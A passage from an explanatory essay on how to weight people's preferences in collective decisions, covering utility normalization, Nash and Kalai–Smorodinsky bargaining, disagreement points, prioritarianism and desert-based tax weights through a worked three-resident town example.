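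The proof needs more than six times as many options as people, so our town of three would need at least 19. Börgers and Choo don't find this unreasonable, since there are probably more possible income tax codes than citizens of the United States. They want to know what an observer's choices would have to look like to reveal relative utilitarianism, and they say they are not defending their conditions as fair. A town that wanted to protect unusual minorities would have a good reason to reject the first condition.

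### Equal spread instead of equal range

The 0–1 scale depends only on each person's best and worst options. Sen thought it dubious to call this fair, because other scales are just as symmetrical. For example, one could set each person's worst option to 0 and scale their utilities to add up to 1.

Another possibility is to give everyone's utilities the same variance. The variance is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, gives everyone a variance of 1. For the town's three projects, this gives the following numbers.

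| | Standard deviation | Multiplier | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.41 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.47 | 2.12 | 0 | 2.12 |
| Cal | 0.46 | 2.17 | 2.06 | 2.17 |
| Total | | | 4.51 | 4.29 |

The library now wins. Ann puts the road halfway between her best and worst options, so it adds nothing to her variance. Ben and Cal put every option at or near the top or bottom of the scale, so their variances are larger, and the rule stretches Ann's numbers more to compensate. This gives her about 15% more weight than Ben, which is more than enough to change the result because the library had lost by only 0.05 on the 0–1 scale.

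William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defend equal variance in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020). Their article is mostly about how someone unsure which moral theory is right should weigh the theories against one another, but they think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people. In their view, a good scale gives each theory or person an "equal say".

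They reject Sen's alternative because it can give unequal influence to two people whose preferences mirror each other. Ben loves one project and is indifferent between the other two. Suppose his sister hates one project and is indifferent between the other two. On Sen's scale, Ben's numbers are 0, 0 and 1, while hers are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so she has half his influence for no good reason.

Their case against 0–1 scaling uses the example of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1% to a theory that forbids all lies and classes every act as either permitted or forbidden. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. On 0–1 scales, a lie is as bad under the second theory as forcing ten billion people into agony is under the first,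 so 0–1 scaling implies that she must tell the truth. Equal variance reduces the influence of a theory that puts nearly everything at one of two extremes. Ben, who rates every project at 0 or 1, is a milder example of the same pattern.

MacAskill and colleagues also offer two general arguments, the first of which is geometrical. We can draw a person's utilities as a point, with one axis for each option. A person who is indifferent between all the options has the same coordinate on every axis and does not affect which option has the highest total. The distance from Ann's point to the nearest point of complete indifference can therefore measure her say. The straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal say means equal variance. If we instead use the largest gap on any single axis, equal say means equal range, as on the 0–1 scale. MacAskill and colleagues admit that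 the straight line is not obviously the right choice, so this argument does not settle whether to equalize variance or range.

The other argument starts from voting power. Suppose we know nothing about what other people want and give Ann slightly more weight. We should then expect the decision to become somewhat better in her own eyes. MacAskill and colleagues prove that only equal variance makes this expected improvement the same for everyone. Their proof counts both how often Ann would change the result and how much she would care about the change. Counting only how often gives a different scale, based on the average gap between two options. It seems right to count both, but the argument assumes we know nothing about other people's preferences, and a town council usually knows a good deal.

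Another problem with equal variance is that it depends on how we count the options. Suppose the architect submits the library in red brick and again in yellow brick, and nobody cares about the colour. With four options, the multipliers become 2.41 for Ann, 2.31 for Ben and 2.39 for Cal, and the park wins by 4.70 to 4.68. The 0–1 scale isn't affected, because nobody's best or worst option has changed. MacAskill and colleagues deal with such cases by giving each option the probability, judged before seeing any evidence, that the decision-maker would face it. If several people are involved, they would all have to use the same probabilities.

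### An incinerator that nobody wants

The 0–1 scale works poorly with extreme options. Suppose the council adds an incinerator to its list. Ben, who lives nearby, rates it at −1, as far below the library as the park is above it. Ann and Cal rate it at 0. Nobody would choose the incinerator, because all three prefer the library.

But Ben's worst option is now the incinerator. On the new scale he gives it 0, the library and the road 0.5, and the park 1. The library's total rises to 1 + 0.5 + 0.95 = 2.45, while the park stays at 2.00. Ben's preference for the park over the library counts half as much as before, because his scale now includes an option he likes even less than the library. A mayor who wants the library could produce this result by asking the planning department to draw up an incinerator scheme that will never be built.

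Karni and Weymark accept that an extra option can reverse the ranking and call this arguably unsatisfactory. Dhillon and Mertens argue that anyone who wants to compare people by their preferences alone has to accept something similar. If we know only that Ann prefers the library and Ben the park, we can't tell who cares more. To find out, we have to ask how each of them ranks the two projects against other options, and the answer then depends on which options we ask about.

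Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, distinguish two ways of taking the other options into account. We can scale each person's utility over the menu, meaning the options the council could actually carry out, or over all possible options, including those not available today. They prove that each method follows from a different small relaxation of Arrow's conditions.

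Peitler and Schlag defend using the menu with an example from Sen. A polite guest may leave the last apple in the bowl but take an apple when there are two, so a choice can reasonably depend on what else is on offer. The same may be true of fairness. But when there are only two options, everyone who has a preference puts one at 1 and the other at 0, so relative utilitarianism becomes a majority vote. If the council drops the road, the park beats the library by 2 to 1, and Cal's near-indifference no longer matters. Majority votes on pairs can also go round in a circle, as they did for the mayor who sided with every majority. MacAskill and colleagues prove that every method of this kind that rescales people's utilities for each menu can produce circles.

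Scaling over all possible options avoids the circles. It also stops the mayor's trick, since Ben's fear of an incinerator counts whether or not anyone has proposed one. But someone has to decide what is possible. As Peitler and Schlag say of a related method, a planner who can pick the reference set can justify nearly any decision. Their own theorem doesn't let the planner pick, but it takes the set of possible options as given. In our town, adding an incinerator next to Ben's house to the set changes the winner from the park to the library.

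The wide scale is also hard to use. Few people could say where a new library falls between the best and worst things that could ever happen to their town. MacAskill and colleagues, who favour a wide scale, agree that we would often have very little idea. They reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not giving a practical procedure, but a council still needs a procedure.

### Mild and intense preferences

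Another objection is that scaling treats people who care a little like people who care a lot. After scaling, a man who slightly prefers the library to every other option has the same range as a woman whose livelihood depends on it. But if he stops caring which option is chosen, he has no influence at all.

Peitler and Schlag discuss a case of this kind from David Pearce. Four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each under one option and 1,000 under the other. A fifth child has a fatal illness, and only the second option provides the cure. If we scale each child's preferences over these two options alone, the extra toys outweigh the cure by four to one. Peitler and Schlag then add four more possibilities, in each of which a different one of the other children dies. One toy is now a tiny part of those children's range because it matters so little compared with their own death. The fifth child's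 whole range still depends on the cure, so the cure outweighs the toys.

The wider scale works here because all five children have about the same amount to lose. It doesn't help when one person's whole range is bigger than another's. Some people think a bigger range shouldn't count for more. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gets so much more out of everything than we do that maximizing a plain sum of utilities would give it all the resources. On a 0–1 scale the monster's range counts as 1, like everyone else's. MacAskill and colleagues describe this as a possible reason for scaling even if the monster's preferences really are that strong, since it may be unfair for one individual to have so much sway. Limiting everyone's range to 1 would also defeat the claim that Robbins's visitor made for his caste.

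The limit can also change how more ordinary policies rank. Peitler and Schlag consider a monopolist who sells to two groups of customers, one more sensitive to price than the other. If the law allows it, the firm charges the price-sensitive group $20 and the other group $35. If it must set a single price, it charges everyone $30. Economists usually compare such policies by consumer surplus, which is what the goods are worth to customers minus what they pay. A single price cuts the first group's surplus from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises the second's from $61,250 to $80,000, so the total rises. Peitler and Schlag divide each group's surplus by what it would be if the firm sold at cost. The first group then falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, while the second rises from 0.25 to only about 0.33. By this measure, allowing two prices is better if the groups are the same size, and a single price is better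 only if price-sensitive customers make up less than about 29% of the total.

But the rule can't distinguish a monster from someone who has more at stake. The possible lives of a person with a painful chronic illness may run from agony to relief, while a neighbour would be fairly content whatever happened, yet the 0–1 scale gives them equal ranges. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argues that crude comparisons, no finer than the nurse's between a crushed hand and a splinter, are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to spend money on disaster relief. He groups Segal's rule with the Nash bargaining solution as methods that use only people's own preferences and reject all comparisons between people, which means they have to ignore even the differences that nobody disputes.

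This seems the most serious objection to computing weights from preferences alone. One can reply that officials who are allowed to judge whose feelings are stronger will favor their friends. That is a good reason to restrict officials where the differences are small or disputed, as they are between Ann and Ben, but not to ignore an obvious difference.

### Incentives to exaggerate

The council also has to find out what people's preferences are, and if it asks them, they may lie. With 0–1 scaling, nobody gains by announcing a utility of 1,000, because the council will divide it by the range. But people can still exaggerate within the range. Suppose the incinerator is on the list, and the library would win by 2.45 to 2.00 if everyone answered honestly. Cal, who only just prefers the park, can claim to dislike the library as much as the road. This lowers the library's total to 1.50, and the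 park wins. Ben could get the same result by pretending not to mind the incinerator, with little risk that it would be chosen, since nobody else wants it either.

A voter who has no idea which options will be in a close race does best to give a 1 to every option better than average for them and a 0 to the rest. If everybody does this, relative utilitarianism turns into approval voting, in which people mark the options they find acceptable and the one with the most marks wins. Approval voting is a respectable way to run an election, but it discards most of the information about strength of preference that the scale was meant to capture.

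Equal variance discourages this kind of exaggeration. If a voter reports more extreme utilities, their variance increases, and the council shrinks all of them to compensate. If every pair of options is equally likely to end up in a close contest, a voter's expected benefit depends on how closely the reported utilities follow the true ones, so the voter does best by reporting honestly.

In a real town, though, people usually know which options could win. Suppose the list has only the original three projects, and Cal knows that the road has no chance. He can put all of his influence into the contest between the library and the park by rating the library and the road at 0 and the park at 1, as Ben does. With equal variance, the library then drops from 4.51 to 2.45, and the park wins with 4.24. Cal could get all the information he needs for this from an opinion poll in the local paper.

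## Can bargaining settle the weights?

People who can't agree on whose preferences are stronger can still make a deal. Ann, Ben and Cal might settle on a lottery between the library and the park without ever comparing their utilities. An observer could then work out the weights the deal implies. To get fair weights this way, we need a theory of which deal people should make.

### Nash's solution

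The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard theory in 1950. He described a bargaining problem by the utilities people could reach if they agreed, including through lotteries, and by the disagreement point, which is what each of them gets if talks fail. A person's gain is their utility from the deal minus their utility at the disagreement point. As Mariotti explains in *Fair Bargains*, Nash required a solution to meet four conditions:

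1. No other deal is better for everyone.
2. If the problem looks the same from each person's position, everyone gains the same amount.
3. Changing the unit or the zero of anyone's utility does not change the deal.
4. Removing options that people would not have chosen anyway does not change the deal, as long as the disagreement point stays the same. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

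Only one rule meets all four. It picks the deal with the largest product of gains,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ),

where d₁ is the first person's utility at the disagreement point, and so on. If we multiply all of Ann's numbers by 10, every deal's product becomes ten times as large, so the same deal still comes first. With a plain sum, the same change was enough to win her the library. Adding a constant to her numbers makes no difference either, because it raises u₁ and d₁ equally.

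Suppose each resident gets their worst outcome, with a utility of 0, if talks fail. We can ignore the road, which the Pareto condition ranks below the library. If the library has probability p and the park 1 − p, Ann gains p, Ben gains 1 − p, and Cal gains 0.95p + (1 − p), or 1 − 0.05p. The product p(1 − p)(1 − 0.05p) is largest when p is about 0.49. With only Ann and Ben, p would be 0.5, so Cal's slight preference for the park lowers it by less than one percentage point.

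### From a deal to weights

We can find weights that support this deal by dividing 1 by each person's gain. Ann gains 0.494, so her weight is 2.03. Ben gains 0.506, for a weight of 1.97, and Cal gains 0.975, for a weight of 1.03. With these weights, the library and the park each total 3.00, and the road totals only about 1.01.

To see why this works, suppose a small change to the deal alters the gains g₁, g₂ and g₃ by δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃. The product of the gains then changes by a proportion of about δ₁/g₁ + δ₂/g₂ + δ₃/g₃. At the deal with the largest product, no possible change can make this expression positive. The same expression is the change in a weighted sum of the gains with weights 1/g₁, 1/g₂ and 1/g₃, so no small change can raise that sum either. Nor can a large change, because if it did, a lottery that gave it a small chance of happening would be a small change that raised the sum.

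The weights also adjust to the units. If Ann's numbers are ten times as large, her gain is also ten times as large, and her weight falls to 0.203. The bargain therefore gives the combined weight (conversion rate times importance) without anyone estimating either factor. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *thirteen ways to split a cake* notes that a standard graduate textbook presents this as proof that the solution involves no comparisons between people, and asks whether that is true.

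The weights contain less information than the deal. Since the library and the park tie at 3.00, every lottery between them also totals 3.00, so a council that took its weights from the bargain and then maximised the weighted sum could build the library. Nash's rule would never choose the library outright, because each project leaves either Ann or Ben with no gain and so has a product of 0, while the lottery has a product of 0.24. The rule ranks the two projects equally and a mixture of them above both, which breaks one of the conditions Harsanyi imposed on his observer. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) finds the same violation when the bargainers are moral theories and the person deciding is unsure which theory is right.

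### Equality and the total

The mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley (1967) looked for weights directly in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*. He distinguished two aims of comparing utilities in a negotiation. Efficiency means making the weighted total as large as possible, and equity means sharing the gains equally. Shapley held that an outcome is acceptable as the value of a game only if some set of weights makes it both efficient and equitable.

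The town's weights pass this test. Under the 0.49 lottery, each resident's gain multiplied by their weight is exactly 1, and no lottery has a weighted total above 3. Matveenko proves in *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights* that in bargaining problems with a smoothly curved frontier, the outcome that passes is always Nash's. Shapley did not think comparisons between people were a basis for a theory. In the text reprinted as *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (1988), he calls them a "derivative concept" that results from the bargain.

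Yaari (1981), in *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash*, linked Shapley's two aims to theories of justice, and Matveenko credits him with naming them "utilitarian" and "egalitarian". Scott Garrabrant (2022), in *Let's pretend that you are a utilitarian*, develops the idea using a veil of ignorance, much like Harsanyi's chance of being anyone. A utilitarian behind the veil needs a probability of being each person and a scale for each person's utility. An egalitarian, who wants the worst-off person to do as well as possible, needs a scale and a zero point. A badly chosen scale can create a utility monster for either of them. The egalitarian's is Oscar the Grouch, who could absorb almost all the town's resources because his utility barely changes whatever anyone does for him. Garrabrant thinks we know something about the probabilities and the zero points but very little about the scales. He proves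 that if we fix the first two, there is a scale on which the utilitarian and the egalitarian both choose the Nash solution.

The scale is unique only if the egalitarian insists on exactly equal gains. In the town, weights of 1.5 for Ann, 1 for Ben and 10 for Cal also make the library and the park tie, at 11. If the library has a chance of 0.4, Ann's and Ben's weighted gains are both 0.6, and any other chance would lower one of them. A milder egalitarian, who only wants the smallest gain to be as large as possible, would therefore accept this lottery too. Garrabrant corrected his original claim of uniqueness after a reader questioned it.

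The agreement between the two views is less clearly a moral achievement. We chose the weights so that everyone's weighted gain would equal 1. A resident who gained almost nothing would get a huge weight, and the weighted gains would still be equal. That doesn't make the deal unfair, but it means the equality isn't evidence that the deal is fair. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* also finds that the compromise puts more emphasis on the total than on equality.

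We can't tell from observed deals which aim people have, either. *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories* (Chambers and Echenique, 2014) considers an outsider who sees how people divided money but doesn't know their utility functions. If the disagreement point is always the same and treats everyone alike, any record that fits the Nash solution also fits a utilitarian or an egalitarian one.

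Brock (1980), in *The Problem of "Utility Weights" in Group Preference Aggregation*, asked how much relative weight a group decision should give to each affected party. He distinguished hypothetical comparisons of utility from operational ones, and connected his theory of weights to the bargaining theory of Nash and Harsanyi. Matveenko's version allows people to have unequal bargaining power. It uses each person's bargaining power as the exponent on their gain before multiplying the gains together, so each person's weight becomes their bargaining power divided by their gain. If Ann has twice as much bargaining power as the others, the library's chance rises from 0.49 to 0.66. Matveenko attributes bargaining power to factors such as political access, media access and reputation, and describes a community whose moral judgments of the parties are a product of propaganda. This is plausible as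 a description of politics, but weights produced this way would not be fair in the sense used here.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

The condition about irrelevant alternatives has attracted the most criticism. Luce and Raiffa suggested that the best outcome a person could have hoped for might reasonably affect what they settle for, even if they were never going to get it. The economist Ken Binmore, whom Mariotti quotes, thought it a mistake to read Nash's conditions as criteria for fair arbitration.

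Suppose Ann and Ben share a workshop, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. One timetable gives Ann 0.625 and Ben 1, and another gives Ann 1.125 and Ben 0. Nash's solution is the first timetable, which gives Ben his largest possible gain and Ann only 56% of hers. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each person should get the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Here that means a 31% chance of the second timetable and a 69% chance of the first, which gives each of them an expected 69% of their largest gain. Like Nash's solution, their rule does not depend on the units used for each person, but it does not satisfy the fourth condition.

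With three people, equal fractions can be wasteful. In the town, a coin toss between the library and the park gives Ann and Ben half of their largest gains and Cal 97.5% of his. To equalise the fractions, the council would have to reduce Cal's gain without helping anyone. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed making the smallest fraction as large as possible, which allows Cal to keep his gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* explains that the two rules give the same result for two people but can differ for more.

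Mariotti has a better argument for Nash, and the workshop numbers come from his example. Suppose the utilities are in a common unit, although the arbitrator doesn't know it. Kalai and Smorodinsky's lottery gives Ann 0.78 and Ben 0.69. A lottery with a 20% chance of the second timetable would give Ann 0.725 and Ben 0.80. The larger gain would rise from 0.78 to 0.80 and the smaller from 0.69 to 0.725, so an arbitrator who doesn't care who gets which gain should prefer this lottery.

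Nash's solution never fails in this way. If another deal beat it with the names swapped, that deal would have a larger product, and Nash's rule would have chosen it. Mariotti proves that every other rule that doesn't depend on the units fails in some case. The proof replaces the disputed fourth condition with a principle of impartiality that both utilitarians and egalitarians accept. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) instead keeps a weaker form of the condition and derives rules that calculate a separate set of weights for each outcome.

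Mariotti's impartiality applies only to gains above the disagreement point. He accepts that his argument works only where that point can legitimately affect the result, and notes that Sen described cases where it is irrelevant to justice.

### What happens if talks fail?

If wage negotiations fail, the workers may strike, but when a town plans by imaginary negotiation, someone has to choose what failure would mean. That choice makes a large difference in the town. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates, including each party's worst outcome, a lottery to pick one party to decide alone, and doing nothing.

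| If talks fail | Library's chance | Ann's weight | Ben's weight | Cal's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets their worst outcome | 0.49 | 2.03 | 1.97 | 1.03 |
| The council builds the road | 0.75 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 1.04 |
| Everyone gets their worst outcome, ignoring the road | 0.33 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 30.00 |
| A resident drawn at random decides | 0.33 | – | – | – |

If an old contract obliges the council to build the road when talks fail, Ann starts from 0.5 and needs a deal less than Ben does, so the library's chance rises to 0.75. Ann's weight stays close to Ben's, because any deal that mixes the library and the park requires weights that make the two projects tie. The weights alone therefore don't show how much better Ann has done.

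Adding a hopeless option can also change the result in the first row. If the mayor adds the incinerator to the list, Ben's worst outcome falls to −1, and the library's chance rises to 0.97. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest considering only outcomes that pass the Pareto condition, so that hopeless options can't move the disagreement point. This excludes the incinerator and the road. Cal's worst outcome is then the library, which he rates at 0.95, so he can gain at most 0.05. The library's chance falls to 1/3 and Cal's weight rises to 30. He hardly cares which project wins, but he shifts the lottery towards the park as much as Ben does. Like 0–1 scaling, this version of bargaining can treat a mild preference as an intense one.

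In the last row, the council draws a name and that person chooses. Ann would choose the library, and Ben and Cal would choose the park, so the library again has a 1/3 chance. Any change from this baseline hurts someone, since a higher chance of the library hurts Ben and a lower one hurts Ann. The baseline therefore determines the result, with no room for bargaining. Every gain is 0, so dividing 1 by the gains gives no weights.

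Vartiainen (2006), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, tries to avoid having to choose a reference point in advance. For two people, he extends Nash's conditions to a rule that selects the deal and the reference point together, maximizing the product of the two people's gains from the deal over the reference point. A worse reference point makes these gains larger, so anyone who can add an option that both people hate may be able to change the result.

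The result of bargaining also depends on which questions are settled together. Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about the library's opening hours, which are worth 19 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and about where to put the recycling bins, which is worth 1 to Ann and 19 to Ben. If they bargain about each question separately, with the worst outcome as the disagreement point, Nash's solution is a coin toss each time, and each can expect 10. If they bargain about both together, each gets their way on the question they care more about and receives 19. The example is adapted from one that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use to criticise the Nash approach, since no one way of dividing up decisions is the right one. Maximising the equally weighted sum would give each of them 19 either way.

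### Threats

In a 1954 lecture, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite used Nash's bargaining problem to argue for one way of dividing playing time fairly between two musicians. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, he was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical question. Braithwaite imagined a pianist and a trumpeter in adjoining rooms who disturb each other when they play at the same time. He gave the trumpeter 27 evenings for every 16 he gave the pianist. The trumpeter preferred both playing at once to silence, while the pianist preferred silence, so the trumpeter had less to fear if bargaining broke down.

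John Rawls objected that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. The problem gets worse when people can make threats. Suppose we start from the first row of the table, and Ben owns a footpath that Ann uses. He says he will close it if talks fail, which would lower Ann's utility to −0.5 and leave his own unchanged. His threat reduces the library's chance from 0.49 to 0.24, so he gets a better deal without having to close the path.

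Defenders of bargaining can reply that this objection applies only to real disagreement points, and that in a hypothetical bargain we can rule out threats and start everyone from a fair position. Rawls wanted fair agreements to "eliminate the bargaining advantages" that history gives people, and took an equal division of income and wealth as the benchmark. Starting from a fair position does remove Ben's footpath from the calculation. But two possible starting points, the worst outcome for everyone and a random decider, both treat the residents alike whatever their names, and they give the library chances of 0.49 and 0.33 respectively. We need some other view of what is fair to choose between them.

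An equal start doesn't remove every advantage either. Suppose Ann and Ben must divide £100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. Ann's utility is proportional to the money she receives. Ben's is proportional to its square root, perhaps because he is poor and the first few pounds matter most to him. Neither can threaten the other, and the disagreement point is the same for both. The product of their utilities, x × √(100 − x), is largest when Ann gets x = £66.67 and Ben gets £33.33. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives Ben slightly more, leaving Ann with about £62. Ben gets less than Ann because he would give up a lot to avoid the risk of ending up with nothing, and a fair disagreement point doesn't change his attitude to risk.

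Even when everybody accepts the benchmark, many deals may improve on it. Rawls considered tax systems that all leave both richer and poorer people better off than equal division would, because lower taxes encourage people to produce more. He favoured the one that is best for the poorer group, and reached it by starting from equality and moving in small steps until further steps would make that group worse off. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, argues that nothing justifies proceeding in these steps. If we compare each system directly with equal division, one with a higher average income than Rawls's choice also benefits everyone, so the benchmark alone can't rule it out.

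A bargain may also be the wrong starting point for a town. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* points out that a bargain requires unanimous consent, while rules for social choice don't assume a status quo to fall back on. Elected councils can act without unanimous consent. If talks break down in the town, the residents will probably vote, and Ben and Cal will choose the park. With that as the disagreement point, Ann has nothing to offer them in return for a chance of the library, and Nash's solution is the park for certain. She can still argue that she deserves a better starting point, but she would have to appeal to fairness rather than bargaining power.

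## Is an equal weight for everyone the fair weight?

Ann could appeal to the principle that everyone's welfare, meaning how well their life goes, counts equally. John Stuart Mill credited his fellow utilitarian Jeremy Bentham with the maxim "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". If we keep the conversion of units separate, as before, the maxim gives everybody an importance of 1. Its defenders mostly assume that we can measure welfare in common units.

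The maxim guarantees people less than it may seem to. *Utilitarianism, Rights and Equality* (2009) notes that commentators usually take it as a reminder to legislators to include everyone's interests in the sum. If closing Ben's street would help enough other people, the council can give Ben's interests full weight and still close it.

Mill thought that equal counting was part of what it means to add up happiness. The philosopher Herbert Spencer had objected that utilitarians need a prior principle, that everyone has an equal right to happiness. Mill replied that they need only hold that equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable, whoever feels them. That is convincing if the value of happiness depends only on its amount. But people who think it also matters who gets a benefit deny this, and Mill gives them no reason to change their minds.

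Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, argued for equal weight by starting with a single life. He held that it is unreasonable to care less about next year's happiness merely because it comes later, since both years are parts of one life. He then treated the good of everybody as a larger whole, with individual lives as its parts. He concluded that nobody's good matters more than anyone else's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless we can expect to produce more good in one case than in the other.

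The weak point is the step from one life to many. Someone who goes to the dentist today benefits later, but if Ann gives up the library so that Ben can have his park, nothing compensates her. Sidgwick also had a more modest principle, which this objection doesn't affect. He held that treating two people differently requires some difference in their natures or circumstances, beyond the fact that they are two people. This puts the burden of proof on Mayor Ann, who gave herself a weight of 0.6, but leaves open which differences would justify an unequal weight. She might say that she is worse off than the others, has earned more consideration, or has more at stake.

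### Equal weights on welfare and on money

Giving everyone's welfare equal weight usually means giving more weight to a poor person's pound than to a rich person's, because an extra pound does more for the poor person. Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, u = ln(y), so that every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. An extra pound then adds about 1/y, which is 0.00005 for someone on £20,000 a year and 0.0000125 for someone on £80,000. With equal weights on welfare, a pound to the first person is therefore worth four times as much as a pound to the second.

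An official who just adds up pounds is therefore counting the richer person's welfare four times as much as the poorer person's. Suppose a scheme gains £300 for the person on £80,000 and costs the person on £20,000 £100. In money, the scheme gains £200. In welfare, the gain is 0.0037 and the loss is 0.0050, so it does more harm than good. (Some governments correct for this with distributional weights.)

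The factor of four depends on the logarithm and on Robbins's working assumption that people get the same welfare from the same income.

### Priority for the worse off

Suppose ill health means that Ben gets less welfare than Ann from the same amount of money. If the council gives everyone's welfare equal weight, it should then spend more on Ann, although she is already better off. Many people think this is unfair to Ben. Sidgwick used Bentham's maxim to favour an equal distribution only when the options had the same total happiness, so the maxim wouldn't help Ben here.

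A prioritarian would give Ben's gains extra weight. In a 1991 lecture, the philosopher Derek Parfit called this position the Priority View, the claim that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". Utilitarians often favour the badly off too, because badly off people are often easier to help. On the Priority View, we should favour them even when they are harder to help.

Giving priority to the worse off is different from believing in equality. Parfit compared it to people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, a benefit to Ben matters more because his life is going badly, and it would matter just as much if Ann didn't exist. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to admit that blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, but a believer in priority doesn't,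 because it would benefit nobody.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes prioritarianism as ranking outcomes by g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ), where w₁ is the first person's welfare and g is a function that always rises but gets flatter. The square root is one such function, but there are many others, and they can rank the same outcomes differently. Parfit discussed the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a family that must choose between a suburb, which is better for a healthy child, and a city, where a sick child could get treatment.

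| | Healthy child | Sick child | Sum | Sum of √w | Sum of −1/w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 | 7.63 | −0.150 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 | 8.00 | −0.151 |

The suburb gives the higher total welfare, and it still wins if we add the square roots of the children's welfare instead. The family moves to the city only if it gives the worse-off child more priority than square roots do. Adding −1/w for each child, where w is the child's welfare, gives just enough priority to favour the city. Parfit thought we have to use our judgement about how much priority to give.

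None of these functions gives a person a fixed weight. With the square root, a small gain to someone at welfare level w counts in proportion to 1/√w. If Ann is at 4 and Ben is at 16, a small gain to Ann counts twice as much as the same gain to Ben. If they swapped levels, Ben's gain would count twice as much as Ann's. An observer estimating this mayor's implied weights would therefore get new ones whenever the residents' welfare levels changed.

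The zero point also matters here, which it didn't in a weighted sum. Suppose we apply the square root to the logarithmic welfare of the same two people, on £20,000 and £80,000. A pound to the poorer person is worth 6.9 times as much as a pound to the richer one if a life on £10,000 a year counts as zero welfare, but only 4.3 times as much if a life on £1 a year does.

One could instead give fixed weights to ranks, such as 3 for whoever is worst off, 2 for the next person and 1 for the best off. But then whether a policy raises the weighted total can depend on people it doesn't affect. Suppose a policy would raise Ann from 10 to 14 and lower Ben from 30 to 23. If Cal is at 5 either way, the total rises from 65 to 66. If he is at 40 either way, it falls from 130 to 128. With priority, Cal adds the same amount to the total with or without the policy, so he makes no difference to the comparison.

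The legal scholar Matthew Adler thinks governments should choose large policies by the expected value of the prioritarian sum (Voorhoeve, *Matthew D. Adler*, 2013). This conflicts with the Pareto condition for lotteries, one of Harsanyi's assumptions. *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?* (Alexandrie, 2023) discusses an example by Toby Ord. Under the first policy, a coin toss leaves Ann and Ben both at 4 if it lands heads and both at 100 if it lands tails. The second policy gives Ann 36 and Ben 49 for certain. The first gives each of them 52 on average and always leaves them equal. But if each person's welfare is scored by its square root, the first policy's expected score is ½(2 + 2) + ½(10 + 10) = 12, while the second scores 6 + 7 = 13. A government following Adler's rule would then choose the second policy, even though it is worse for both people in expectation and less equal.

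Prioritarians can answer the objection in the example by holding that people should be cautious about their own welfare. A lottery that gives someone more welfare on average would then not always be better for that person.

Alexandrie describes another solution. For each outcome, we find the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, and we average those levels. The coin policy then scores 52, and the certain policy scores (6.5)² = 42.25. This rule is still prioritarian about certain outcomes and maximises an expected value, so by Harsanyi's theorem it must still break the Pareto condition in some cases. Suppose a coin toss would put either Ann or Ben at 10 and the other at 0. Each has an expected welfare of 5, but the rule ranks 4 each for certain above the toss. That result seems much easier to accept than Ord's, because the toss is sure to leave one of them with nothing.

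### Earned and unearned income

Equal weights have another consequence that many people reject. Suppose two people earn £100,000 between them, and taxes wouldn't change how hard either of them works. If both have logarithmic utility, the sum of their utilities is largest when each keeps £50,000, whoever earned the money. A utilitarian government would stop short of this only because, in reality, taxes do affect how hard people work.

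In *Generalized Social Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, Saez and Stantcheva (2016) let the weights reflect views about what people deserve. In the standard theory, the weight on an extra pound for Ann is her importance multiplied by the welfare the pound would bring her. Saez and Stantcheva replace this product with a number that directly expresses a judgment of fairness. A tax system is then optimal if no small reform that keeps the budget balanced would produce weighted gains in money that exceed the weighted losses.

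For example, Ann earns £40,000 and Ben receives £40,000 from a trust fund. The logarithm gives their pounds the same weight. Someone who thinks Ben did nothing to deserve his income might give Ann's pounds a weight of 1 and Ben's a weight of 0.5. Moving £100 from Ben to Ann then counts as a gain of 50. Saez and Stantcheva also use the weights to separate benefit claimants whom the public considers deserving from those it considers "free loaders". They ran a small online survey to show how to turn public opinion into weights.

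The method can represent almost any view of desert, so it is useful for describing what people believe but less useful for finding out whether they are right. Mill noted that people disagree about whether a talented worker deserves higher pay for producing more, or only the same pay as anyone else who tries as hard. A survey would show which side has more supporters. If the public considers some group undeserving out of prejudice, the weights will reflect that prejudice.

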